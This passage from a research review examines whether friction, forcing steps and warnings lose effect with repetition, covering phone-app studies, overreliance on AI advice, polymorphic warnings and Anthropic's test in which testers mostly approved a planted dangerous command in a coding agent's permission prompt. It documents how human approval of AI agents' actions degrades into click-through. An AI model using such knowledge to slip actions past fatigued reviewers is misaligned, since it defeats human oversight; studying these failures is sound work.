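About a quarter of the users took at least one break, which the researchers defined as a gap of more than 48 hours between interruptions. Most breaks lasted about two days, and people were most likely to start one on a Friday. Attempts rose sharply just before a break, were high again in the first hour after it, and then dropped within hours. Part of both peaks comes from this definition, since a break starts with a person's last recorded attempt and ends with the next one. Some breaks may have been weekends when people just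 didn't use the apps.

People gave up a larger share of attempts just after a break than a day or so later. This looks like the recovery and renewed decline expected from habituation, though a return of careless attempts during the break would produce the same pattern. Haliburton and colleagues concluded that the effect of the friction does not last after people stop using it. The company behind one sec is more optimistic, stating on its research page that the app changes habits "deeply and sustainably".

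### Why the effect might grow

An interruption could become more effective over time if it weakened the habit of opening the app. Its effect would then depend less on the user's willingness to think afresh each time. Someone who taps Instagram whenever they are bored normally gets an immediate reward. With one sec, the tap brings a wait and sometimes nothing else, so boredom should gradually stop triggering the tap.

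The learning formula that Wang and colleagues applied to the catheter alert can illustrate this:

new strength = old strength + α × (reward − old strength)

Here the reward is 1 if an attempt ends with the app open and 0 if the user gives up. If the habit starts at full strength, 1, and people give up a third of their attempts, as they did overall in the 13-week study, the strength drifts down to about 0.67. With α at 0.01 and 13 or 14 attempts a day, the study's average, nine tenths of the fall happens in the first 17 days. That resembles the observed curve, but the match depends on α. At 0.05, the same fall takes less than four days.

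The breaks fit this explanation less well. The formula predicts that a habit that regrows over a weekend will take days to weaken again, but people's attempts dropped within hours of their return. Deterrence would work that quickly, because people who know that a tap brings a six-second wait may not bother, and they can start tapping again as soon as the wait is removed. Habituation should not remove this effect, because the wait stays the same length however often people face it.

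### Friction assigned by researchers

People may install one sec when their phone use is unusually high, so their use might have fallen without the app. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes an experiment with teenagers that helps to rule this out. The authority recorded the social media use of 269 volunteers aged 13 to 17 for two weeks without interrupting them, then randomly assigned each to one of three versions of one sec for four weeks.

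One group had to wait six seconds each time they opened the app. Another had to set a time limit at each opening and complete a small task to extend it. The third had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt, but only every fifth time.

Waiting cut daily use by 36%, and planning cut it by 31%. Both reductions appeared immediately and held steady for four weeks. The questions made little difference. The study had no untreated group, but the group given the questions was close to one. Its use stayed steady, so the season or the tracking is unlikely to have caused the drop in the other groups.

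The immediate effect fits deterrence better than a slowly weakening habit. But counting openings can exaggerate the benefit, because the teenagers who had to wait opened social media 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same experiment, interprets this as a shift from automatic checking to more deliberate use. The teenagers may also have stayed longer to avoid waiting again.

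A smaller trial did have an untreated group. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 70 iPhone users Wellspent, an app that fills the screen with a reminder when users exceed a limit they set. Over three weeks, the Wellspent group's average daily time on the app they found most problematic fell from 77 to 46 minutes, while the untreated group's rose from 59 to 63. These averages cover only the 45 people with complete data.

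Wellspent's users were interrupted far more often than they would be by most forcing steps. In their first week with the app, they received 19,522 reminders, or about 80 per person per day, and stopped using social media within a minute of 33% of them. The following week, they did so after 34% of reminders. But using the app was voluntary by then, and about a fifth of the group had stopped. If those people were the most tired of the reminders, their departure could have hidden a decline in the response rate.

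The effect of very light friction seems to fade sooner. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* describes an experiment that used built-in iPhone features as nudges, which were easy to opt out of and caused no intense friction. People's old pattern of phone use began to return after a few days.

### Pop-ups and gradual friction

*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared friction that arrives all at once with friction that builds up. For seven days, an app tracked how long people scrolled through short videos. After 15 minutes without a pause, it did one of three things at random: showed a pop-up suggesting a break, covered the screen with a growing number of dark spots, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The spots and vibrations took three and a half minutes to reach full strength. The analysis covered the 104 people who had encountered all three.

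| | Pop-up | Vibration | Dark spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until people stopped scrolling | 7 s | 28 s | 56 s |
| Delay after which ratings had clearly dropped | 62 s | 66 s | 163 s |

The paper reports that the pop-up "quickly lost impact", but this happened within a single bout of scrolling, so it is not evidence of habituation. People who stopped soon after the pop-up appeared rated it highly, while those who scrolled on for another minute or more rated it lower. Ratings of the dark spots held up for longer, perhaps because the spots were still spreading long after the pop-up would have gone. The study therefore suggests that a single prompt does little for someone who has already ignored it, while friction that keeps building has another chance to stop them.

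The study by Meinhardt and colleagues provides almost no evidence about repeated use. The typical participant met each type of intervention only three times in the week, and the paper says that habituation remains unexplored. The pop-up resembled reminders that TikTok and Instagram already show, so its quick effect might mean that a familiar prompt can still work. But participants were paid for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only after they stopped scrolling, so they had a reason to stop that ordinary users don't have.

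### Early gains and a plateau

An effect can also stop growing without disappearing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, tested videos in which AI had put the participant's face on a fitter person's body. Each day for 28 days, one group watched these videos before doing wall-sits and crunches to exhaustion, while a control group did the exercises without the videos.

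The group with the videos improved faster at first, but its improvement slowed after about two weeks. By the last week, the two groups were improving at the same rate. The video group was still ahead, with gains since each person's first day that were 31 percentage points larger on wall-sits and 28 larger on crunches. Its interest in the exercise had peaked around days five to seven and then fallen toward the control group's level. He and colleagues suggest that people grew used to the videos but had by then adopted the fitter self as their own goal.

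It is hard to show with exercise that an intervention keeps working, because strength accumulates. If the videos had stopped motivating anyone on day 15, the extra training of the first two weeks could still have left that group stronger on day 28. A claims handler's judgment doesn't accumulate in this way, since careful thought about one claim helps with the next only if the handler learns something from it. The videos also aren't friction, because they encourage people to exercise more instead of getting in their way.

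Only 15 of the 31 participants remained at the end. The control participants who stayed had reported more interest in the exercise at the start than those who left, which should have made the videos' advantage harder to detect. But with so few people, the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

### Who is missing from the data

The longest studies have the weakest comparisons, and the study with an untreated group was the shortest:

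| Study | People | Time with friction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grüning and colleagues | 280 new users | 6 weeks | Their own first week |
| Haliburton and colleagues | 1,039 existing users | 13.4 weeks on average | Their own earlier use |
| Danish Competition and Consumer Authority | 269 teenagers | 4 weeks | Two weeks without friction, and each other |
| Mertens and colleagues | 70 adults | 2 weeks | An untreated group |

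Dropout matters most in the 13-week study. The researchers recruited people through a banner inside the one sec app, so anyone who had already tired of the app and deleted it could not take part. The averages for later months also include only people who had kept the app that long. Average attempts could therefore decline steadily partly because people who never benefited had left the sample.

Self-selection affects the shorter studies too. Of the 792 people who registered for the short-video experiment, 524 never installed its app, many because of download problems or the burden of a week-long study. People who accept friction may also respond to it unusually well. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, Grüning's dissertation, reports a field study of 1,809 people in which self-awareness and a tendency to reflect predicted who changed their behavior and who kept to the program.

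Several of the researchers also have a stake in the results. Grüning is one sec's lead scientist, and the app's developer co-wrote both one sec papers. One author of the Wellspent trial is affiliated with the company that makes Wellspent. The Danish authority worked with Grüning and the developer but did the analysis itself.

### Chosen friction and imposed friction

Someone who installs one sec has already decided that they open Instagram too often. The interruption reminds them of their own goal, and they achieve it if they then decide not to open Instagram. They can also switch one sec off for a weekend. A claims handler, by contrast, wants to settle the claim, and a forcing step delays that.

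| | Phone app | Forcing step at work |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the interruption | Usually the user | Usually the employer |
| What counts as success | The user stops | The user judges the advice correctly |
| What happens if the user backs out | The user gets some time back | The work is still there |

The friction worked for four weeks even though the Danish teenagers did not choose which kind they got, which suggests that people don't have to pick it themselves. But the teenagers had volunteered for a study of their social media use, and they could meet the app's requirement by doing nothing, an option employees rarely have.

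The second row of the table shows the larger obstacle. A phone app only needs to make one action less frequent, so it can succeed just by being a nuisance. If a forcing step made handlers reject AI advice more often regardless of its quality, they would catch more errors but also reject more good recommendations. If it deterred them from using the AI, the insurer would lose any benefit the AI provided.

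### What might carry over

Deterrence could still be useful when an employer wants to stop one particular action, such as approving a long list of AI suggestions in a single click. A six-second wait on the "accept all" button would delay people as much in the third month as on the first day. But the wait might only change how people click, since requiring a separate click for each suggestion made no visible difference in the experiment by Tao and colleagues.

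It may also be worth copying the easy way to back out, which had the largest effect in the one sec experiment. In most dialogs that present AI advice, accepting the advice is the quickest way to finish. The insurer's software could put a button for keeping the handler's own verdict beside the one for accepting the AI's, or let the handler pass a doubtful claim to a colleague. This would make it easier to act on a doubt, though it would not make anyone think.

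Employers could also let people decide when the step appears. A handler who knows they get careless late in the day might ask for it only after four o'clock, and another might ask for it only on claims above a certain amount. The step would then serve a goal the handler shares. But the handlers who most need it may be the least likely to ask for it, and someone with a daily target has a good reason to turn it off.

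The parts of these apps that most resemble a forcing step had the least effect. The message asking people to deliberate had no effect in the one sec experiment, and the questions about motives and feelings barely changed what the Danish teenagers did, though the questions appeared at only one in five app openings. Delays, time limits and reminders had a lasting effect on how much people used an app. None of these studies measured whether people kept thinking carefully each time, which a forcing step depends on.

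## Do forcing steps in AI-assisted work lose their effect?

Some forcing steps probably lose their effect with repeated use, but no one seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would give people the same forcing step for weeks, include some wrong AI advice, and compare how many errors they catch with how many people without the step catch. The best evidence of a decline comes from permission prompts, which require a click but no reasoning, and it covers only single sessions. The studies that lasted for days or years mostly looked at AI use without forcing steps.

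### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally asked users for permission before actions such as running a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over by default on most of its plans. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment on how well people screen these actions themselves.

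Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

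Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Without a prompt the command would have run, so the share that people catch measures the prompt's benefit. On these figures, the prompt lost about 70% of its benefit within one session. This is the clearest sign of a decline in any study of AI-assisted work, but it comes from Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing the prompts, and a low catch rate helped its case. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic left out details that would help outsiders judge them, such as how many testers were in the early and late groups.

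### How much of the failure repetition explains

Repetition within the session explains only a small part of the testers' poor performance. If they had kept catching 17% of dangerous commands, as they did early on, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. The decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. It would matter more for someone always past the fiftieth prompt, who would miss 95 dangerous commands in 100, but testers already missed 83 in 100 early in a session.

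Some of the early testers may have used coding agents before, though, and all of them must have dismissed thousands of other dialogs. If habituation or a habit of clicking through carried over, repetition before the study could explain some of the early misses. Other testers may not have recognized the command as dangerous, or may not have cared because they had nothing of their own to lose. In browser research, many participants have admitted that a laboratory setting made them less cautious. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may instead have made them more cautious.

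The drop from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who saw it late may have differed from the rest. Suppose half of the testers read each prompt and catch 30% of dangerous commands, while the other half click through and catch 4%. Together they catch 17%. The readers get through fewer prompts in the same time, so nearly everyone who reaches the fiftieth prompt is clicking through, and the catch rate there is about 5%. The rate has fallen by 12 points although nobody has become less careful. Anthropic could have prevented this by placing the dangerous command at random and making sure that every tester reached it, but it does not say in the announcement whether it did.

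Even if individual testers did become less careful, the reason is unclear. After answering 50 prompts, they may have been tired, or they may have reasonably expected another harmless request after seeing 50 in a row. Fading attention and habit could each cause the same decline. Nobody tested them again the next day to see whether they had recovered.

The biggest limit in applying Anthropic's experiment to forcing steps is that a permission prompt asks for a decision without requiring any thought beforehand, much like the "Proceed" button given to the control group in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. Anthropic's experiment therefore shows what may happen to a plain approval click under repetition. A step that makes people write down their own answer first might keep its effect better, or it might lose it in the same way once people find a stock response.

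### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively. But a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal, and Anthropic says that most requests are probably safe and routine. The experiment is much more informative than the usage data because measuring attention requires knowing how often people approve requests they should refuse.

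Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product, so the share of requests that users turn down seems to have more than halved. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have become better at choosing sensible actions, or the mix of users may have changed.

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans and 3% of permission prompts, so they do not approve everything the agent shows them. The difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because people can reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach, whereas a single command gives them less to disagree with. Still, users might be more engaged when a forcing step is attached to a plan than when one is attached to each command.

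Permission prompts also lose their effect when users turn them off, which employers can prevent only if they control the settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. This makes long-term approval records harder to interpret, because they lose data on the people most tired of prompts and the commands those people were most tired of approving.

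### What developers say about their own care

Interviews and surveys can cover months of real work, which the experiment could not, but they depend on people noticing and admitting that they have become careless. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Of the respondents, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.

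The researchers also interviewed 18 practitioners, who gave several reasons for paying less attention. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept being similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that the agent was meant to save time, yet "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others mentioned deadlines or relied on a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little harm. Only the first reason is clearly about repetition. A developer who pays less attention when using a sandbox is responding sensibly to lower stakes, and one with three hours to deliver might skip even the first prompt.

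People can also become more careful, as one interviewee did after reading "horror stories" about agents. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than what a person wants, so software should not treat them as permission to stop asking.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. They asked about seven types of action, from reading sensitive files to running destructive commands. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved requests for at least one of these types without close review. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or other outside tools.

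Developers who reviewed their agents' code carefully were not much more careful with approval prompts. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The careful reviewers had evidently not given up on checking the agent's work, but they checked the code and let individual actions through. An action such as deleting a file or exposing a password may leave no trace in the code.

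Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. If developers ignore prompts because they think the risk is low, hearing about incidents should make them more careful. Perhaps they believe that such things happen to other people, or no longer weigh the risk each time a prompt appears.

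This survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show that anyone became less careful. Wu and colleagues also mention records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted their attention from the approval prompts to the agent's work. If so, the prompts would have stopped working as a forcing step, but users would still have been overseeing the agent in another way.

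*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a paper on how engineers use coding agents, suggests that participants' familiarity with one agent may have encouraged them to rely on quick, intuitive checks. It recommends adding forcing steps to these tools. The link with familiarity is the paper's interpretation, but if familiarity does make people check less, forcing steps might also lose their effect as people get used to them.

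People may also want more prompts than they can use. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them. Yet most oversteps happened because a person had explicitly approved the action when asked.

### Fifty decisions in one sitting or ten

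A forcing step works against people's tendency to follow AI advice, so it matters whether that tendency grows with practice. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether people over-rely on AI in experiments because they have to work through long, tedious series of tasks.

The 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. A simple AI model's prediction appeared above each biography, and nobody had to complete a forcing step. Zhang and colleagues put exactly one wrong prediction in each of the ten blocks of five tasks so they could track overreliance throughout. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. Half of the conditions also highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction as an explanation.

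These are the shares of people who followed the wrong prediction, worked out from the published regression:

| | First block | Tenth block |
|---|---|---|
| One session, with or without explanations | 47% | 60% |
| Ten sessions, with explanations | 58% | 71% |
| Ten sessions, without explanations | 56% | 51% |

In three of the four conditions, overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points. People also worked faster. Without explanations, the estimated time per task fell from 24 seconds to 10 in the single session and from 51 to 26 in the split sessions. Participants in the split sessions may have been slower throughout because many used their phones.

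If tiredness had caused the rise in overreliance, an hour's break after every five tasks should have prevented it. Overreliance still rose in the split sessions with explanations. It fell slightly in those without explanations, and the difference in trend was statistically significant. But Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this exception, and each condition had only about a dozen people, so one person's answer could move a block's result by eight points. They also suspect that splitting the work did not make it much less tiresome, since participants complained about the number of sessions.

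Zhang (2025) later suggested more generally, in the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, that people may become more likely to overrely on an AI system as they grow familiar with it, whether they use it in long or short sessions. That fits three of the conditions, but Zhang does not mention the fourth when making this suggestion.

If overreliance grows without a forcing step, the step could become more valuable over time even as the people using it get worse at catching errors. Suppose claims handlers with the step catch six errors in ten at first and five later, while those without it go from four to two. The step's benefit has then grown from two extra errors caught in every ten to three.

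### When familiarity does not increase reliance

Other studies with long series of tasks are more encouraging. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate AI model. People trusted the accurate model more, and their stated trust in it rose over the series. The trust they showed in their behavior did not decline. However, the experiment measured trust and reliance without a forcing step. Continuing to follow accurate advice is also not a failure of attention, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would have caught an occasional error.

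People can also start to rely on AI less. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm made people skeptical of its later advice. It also mentions a field experiment with a judge who decided whether to release defendants before trial, sometimes with an algorithm's help. The researchers found no sign that help in earlier cases changed the judge's later decisions, though their test may have been too weak to detect a change.

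The longest experience with a workplace system comes from interviews by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025). In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, they spoke to logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts had come to trust it despite knowing its flaws, though frequent changes to the system disrupted that trust. They still overrode some of its decisions, including correct ones, to protect their colleagues' well-being.

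So even after years of use, these experts did not automatically approve the AI's proposals. They had a reason to step in that the system did not take into account, and they knew the people its plans affected. A claims handler who never meets the claimants might have less reason to keep checking the proposals. However, the interviews were about trust and did not measure how many of the system's errors the experts missed.

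### Chess players who choose to check

Riedl and Bogert's *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) covers far more people over a far longer period, but a different activity. It uses more than five years of data on 52,000 players from the chess site Lichess. After a game, players can ask an AI to go through it move by move and show what they should have played, which they do for 15% of games. The AI gives no advice during the game, so the study does not measure overreliance, and nothing forces players to think before they see the analysis.

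Riedl and Bogert found no average gain from using the feedback once they accounted for which players asked for it. Players who used it appeared to improve, but more motivated and more skilled players were more likely to ask for it and would have improved more anyway.

Any long-term study of a forcing step that people can switch off would face the same problem as the phone-app studies. If the insurer made its step optional, the handlers who kept it might catch more errors only because they were more careful to begin with. Short experiments avoid this by giving everyone the step whether or not they want it, but they can't show who would still be using it after a year.

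### Two weeks with an AI that only asks questions

Among studies lasting more than a day, the closest thing to a forcing step is a journaling tool for actors. Actors often write diary entries in a character's voice to work out the character's motives, but many give up because they are too tired to start after rehearsals. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) describes a tool that uses the actor's script to pose three questions a day about the role. The tool won't write any of the entry, so the actor has to do the thinking.

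Kang tested the tool with 29 professional and student actors for 14 days. After a period of ordinary journaling, each actor spent one phase using the tool and another writing freely without it, in an order that varied between actors. With the tool, they reported less mental effort and more motivation, and their entries used a wider range of words. After the tool was removed, they gave an average rating of 4.87 out of 7 when asked whether they remembered its style of questioning or asked themselves similar questions.

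This suggests that people will put up with having to think for themselves over a period of days, at least when the questions help them do something they want to do. But the alternative was a blank page. A forcing step normally competes with an AI that offers a finished answer, which would be much more tempting. The tool also gave no advice that could be wrong, so the study could not measure overreliance. Kang reports averages for each phase rather than each day, so an early benefit could have shrunk without showing up in the results. The questions were also tailored to the role and the stage of rehearsal, so the actors were not answering the same prompt repeatedly.

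The studies differ in what they repeated and what they measured:

| Study | Repetition | Did people face a forcing step? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One session, in some cases with 50 or more prompts | No, only a click to approve | Whether people caught one dangerous command |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 decisions, in one session or ten | No | Overreliance |
| Kahr and colleagues (2023) | 20 decisions | No | Trust and reliance |
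| Kahr and colleagues (2025) | Several years of work | No | Trust, through interviews |
| Riedl and Bogert | Over five years of games | No | Learning from feedback |
| Kang | 14 days, partly with the tool | Something close to one | Effort, motivation and writing |

Even the field's more rigorous studies rarely examine change over time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic help with decisions and found that only 51 (19%) addressed the possibility that people's behavior changes with continued use. More than half of the trials were in medicine, where clinicians may use the same system every day for years.

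The best long-running evidence on a step that blocks people until they respond is still the hospital trial of the warfarin alert, whose effect weakened but did not disappear. This suggests that forcing steps in AI-assisted work are more likely to lose some of their effect than all of it. But the trial involved no AI advice and only a few alerts per clinician, so it is weak evidence about someone who meets a forcing step 100 times a week.

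### Prompts that people come to depend on

A forcing step could also fail its users while still appearing to work. Besides the worry that people learn to answer repeated prompts without thinking, de Jong raises the possibility that the prompts replace a person's own habit of reflecting. Professionals who question AI advice only when the software prompts them to may never learn to do it on their own. If their employer then switches to software without the prompts, they may stop questioning the advice.

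These two worries call for different responses. If people answer the prompt without thinking, they will probably catch fewer errors even while it is still in place, and the employer should change or remove it. If people have come to depend on the prompt, they will probably keep catching errors as long as it appears and do worse once it is gone, so the employer should be careful about removing it. A worker could develop both problems in turn, first leaving the reflection to the prompt and then learning to answer it with a stock phrase.

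Dependence is so far only a conjecture. The actors' answers after Kang's study are weak evidence against it, since they suggest that people kept up some of the questioning without the tool. But their rating of 4.87 is not far above the midpoint of the scale, and remembering a style of questioning is easier than applying it to plausible but wrong advice. The actors also had a personal interest in learning to question their roles, whereas a claims handler may be happy to leave the questioning to the software.

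De Jong also points out that novices and experts need different amounts of support. A novice may learn from having to reach an answer before seeing the AI's, while an expert who can judge the advice directly may find this tedious. The same handler could be a novice in the first month and an expert two years later. The step would then contribute less because the handler needed less support, and trying to restore its earlier benefit would mean making an experienced person do work that no longer helps.

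## Does varying the prompt prevent the fade or postpone it?

Varying a prompt seems to postpone the fade. In the longest test, at three weeks, people obeyed a warning more when its appearance kept changing, but they still obeyed it less at the end than at the start. Designers can also vary what the user has to do or the question in the prompt. Those changes may suit forcing steps better, but tests of them have been short.

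### Three things a designer can change

Each kind of change works against a different cause of fading. At the invented insurer, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Cause it works against | What the handler can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The look | The dialog is blue one day and yellow the next | Fading attention | Notice the dialog and type the usual phrase |
| The action | "Pay" and "Refuse" swap places, or the handler must retype the amount claimed | A click-through habit | Complete the new action without judging the claim |
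| The question | "Which document shows when the leak began?" replaces "Give a reason" | Gaming with a stock answer | Find a new stock answer |

If a handler skips the thinking because the AI is nearly always right, changing the dialog's appearance or question doesn't remove that reason. Writing a question about a particular claim also takes more work than changing the dialog's color, because software can pick a color at random but has to process the claim to write the question.

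### From twelve designs to four

Most research on variation concerns polymorphic warnings, which change appearance each time they are shown. Much of it comes from a group at Brigham Young University. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) report that a changing warning resisted habituation better than ordinary ones in two experiments, one using brain scans and the other tracking mouse movements.

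The group designed twelve ways to vary a warning, based on earlier research on what makes warnings noticeable. It tested them on people in a brain scanner and kept the four that held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appears, and making it grow. Vance and colleagues used these four in the five-day scanner study, and the variations slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it.

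Brain activity is an imperfect way to choose among designs. A moving image may well produce more activity in visual areas than a still one, whether or not anyone reads the text. The design that does best in one session also may not stay effective the longest.

### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment by Vance and colleagues measured what people did on their own phones. The participants were students who believed they were evaluating an independent app store, but the researchers had built it. Each weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps in a new category, and the students had to install three and rank them.

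Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper. But 37% of the warnings included a permission that the students had been told to refuse: charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started.

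The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and changed every time for the other 47. The researchers made 16 designs for the second group, half of them animated, and gave each student a new set of four every four days.

| | Fixed appearance | Changing appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Risky apps refused at the start | 87% | 87% |
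| Risky apps refused at the end | 55% | 76% |
| Fall in the odds of refusing, per warning seen | 2.7% | 1.2% |

The final difference of 21 percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance. It is also the best evidence that changing a prompt's appearance affects behavior as well as eye movements. In *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), Bonnie Anderson says that even a few variations can have a substantial effect, and that the difficulty is getting people to pay attention "without being annoyed".

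Annoyance may have affected the result. The analysis left out another 32 students who had dropped out during the first seven days. If some of them left because the changing warnings irritated them, the students who remained in that group were unusually tolerant.

As Vance and colleagues point out, students in both groups could learn that ignoring a warning did no harm. Students who saw changing warnings still stayed much more careful, which is a good argument that the gap between the groups had some cause other than lost belief in the danger. It doesn't show what caused the decline within each group.

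The analysis also included only the warnings with a risky permission, so it cannot show whether the changing warnings helped students tell risky apps from safe ones or just made them refuse more apps of both kinds. Refusing was easy for the students because they could pick another app from the list, whereas a loan officer who rejects a sound recommendation may lose the bank a customer.

The experiment is most relevant to forcing steps whose wording changes in ways the user has to notice. The students knew in advance which four permissions to look for, so they had to read the list but hardly had to think about it. A red background does not help with the different task of judging whether an AI system has misread an insurance claim.

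### How long the delay lasts

The published odds of refusing a risky app fell a little under half as fast with the changing warnings, so as a rough estimate, these would take a little over twice as long to lose the same amount of their effect. If the trend had continued, the refusal rate in the group with changing warnings would have fallen from 76% to 55% after about 80 more warnings, or 17 more weekdays at the students' pace. A claims handler who sees 20 prompts a day would reach 80 in four days.

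This estimate could be too pessimistic, because responses to a repeated stimulus often level off. It could also be too optimistic for the claims handler, who has much less time to recover between prompts than the students had.

Familiarity with the individual designs may not explain the whole decline. With 16 designs and about 71 warnings per student, each student in the changing group saw a given design only four or five times. Either habituation carried over from one design to the next, or students became careless for other reasons, such as learning that nothing bad happened. Adding more designs might do little to reduce the carryover and would not address the other reasons.

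An employer would also run out of designs, because the experiment's rate of roughly one new design per weekday would require about 250 over a working year. Reusing old designs may not work as well. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which a new warning design made people more alert, but their habituation returned when they saw the old design again.

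No trial of a changing prompt seems to have lasted for months, so nobody knows whether the advantage settles at some lower level or disappears.

### Moving the buttons

Changing a dialog's color may not stop people from clicking through it out of habit, because the button is still where they expect it. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, instead changed how users had to respond. Their dialogs listed the options in a new random order each time, and the option that finally opened an email attachment stayed inactive for a few seconds. They reasoned that people are less likely to click automatically when a dialog keeps changing.

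*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes the test in detail. Participants played an office worker with ten unread emails, each with a Word attachment. Two attachments were necessary for the job, and the other eight came with signs of an attack, such as a reference to a meeting that never took place. Each participant went through one set of emails with Thunderbird's ordinary dialogs and then a second set with the new dialogs.

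| Average for 13 participants | Ordinary dialogs | New dialogs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky attachments opened, out of 8 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Necessary attachments opened, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Time to finish | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |

Only the first difference was significant. People kept opening the attachments they needed, so the new dialogs did not make them refuse everything. The app store experiment lacks this check because it did not report on safe apps.

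The result is still weak evidence for moving the buttons. Thunderbird's ordinary dialogs gave no warning, whereas the new ones warned about viruses, asked whether the user knew the sender and expected the attachment, and explained the tricks that attackers use. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement. The study also excluded five people who had opened fewer than half of the risky attachments with the ordinary dialogs. Some of the remaining participants had probably been more careless than usual in the first round and would have done better in the second anyway.

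The benefit did not fade during the session, and it grew after people had opened about three risky attachments. Villamarín Salomón attributes this growth to people discovering how much effort the new dialogs required. If so, the effort deterred them, and the random order may have contributed little. Sessions lasted at most about an hour and a half, too short to show whether people would get used to the dialogs.

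Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón also tested a version that warned users that auditors would see their answers and could suspend them for unjustified ones. Users opened even fewer risky attachments with it. Moving a button makes it harder to click automatically but does not stop users from deliberately answering falsely, whereas an auditor might.

### Making people handle the text

Another approach keeps the dialog the same but makes people act on the part of it that changes. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues call such a feature an attractor, an interface element that draws or forces attention to the part of a dialog that matters. They tested several in a dialog that asked whether to install software, where the important part was the publisher's name:

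- Swipe: the user must move the mouse across the name from left to right before the "install" option works.
- Type: the user must retype the name, and the dialog blocks pasting.
- Reveal: the name disappears and then fades back in over a few seconds, letter by letter, and the "install" option stays inactive until it has finished.

These attractors appeared only when the user moved the mouse toward "install". Anyone who wanted to cancel could do so immediately.

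The first experiment tested the attractors on 2,277 people, recruited online, who had never seen them. Participants were reviewing online games when a website appeared to require new software. For some, the publisher was "Microsoft", and for others it was the imitation "Miicr0s0ft". A good attractor should reduce installations of the imitation but not of the genuine software.

The third experiment tested the effect of repetition. Participants had five minutes to answer as many identical dialogs as they could, and only "Yes" worked. The attractor pointed to a line that counted the dialogs answered. After two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. By then, people whose attractor delayed them had seen about 22 dialogs.

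| | Installed genuine software | Installed the imitation | Obeyed the changed message the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
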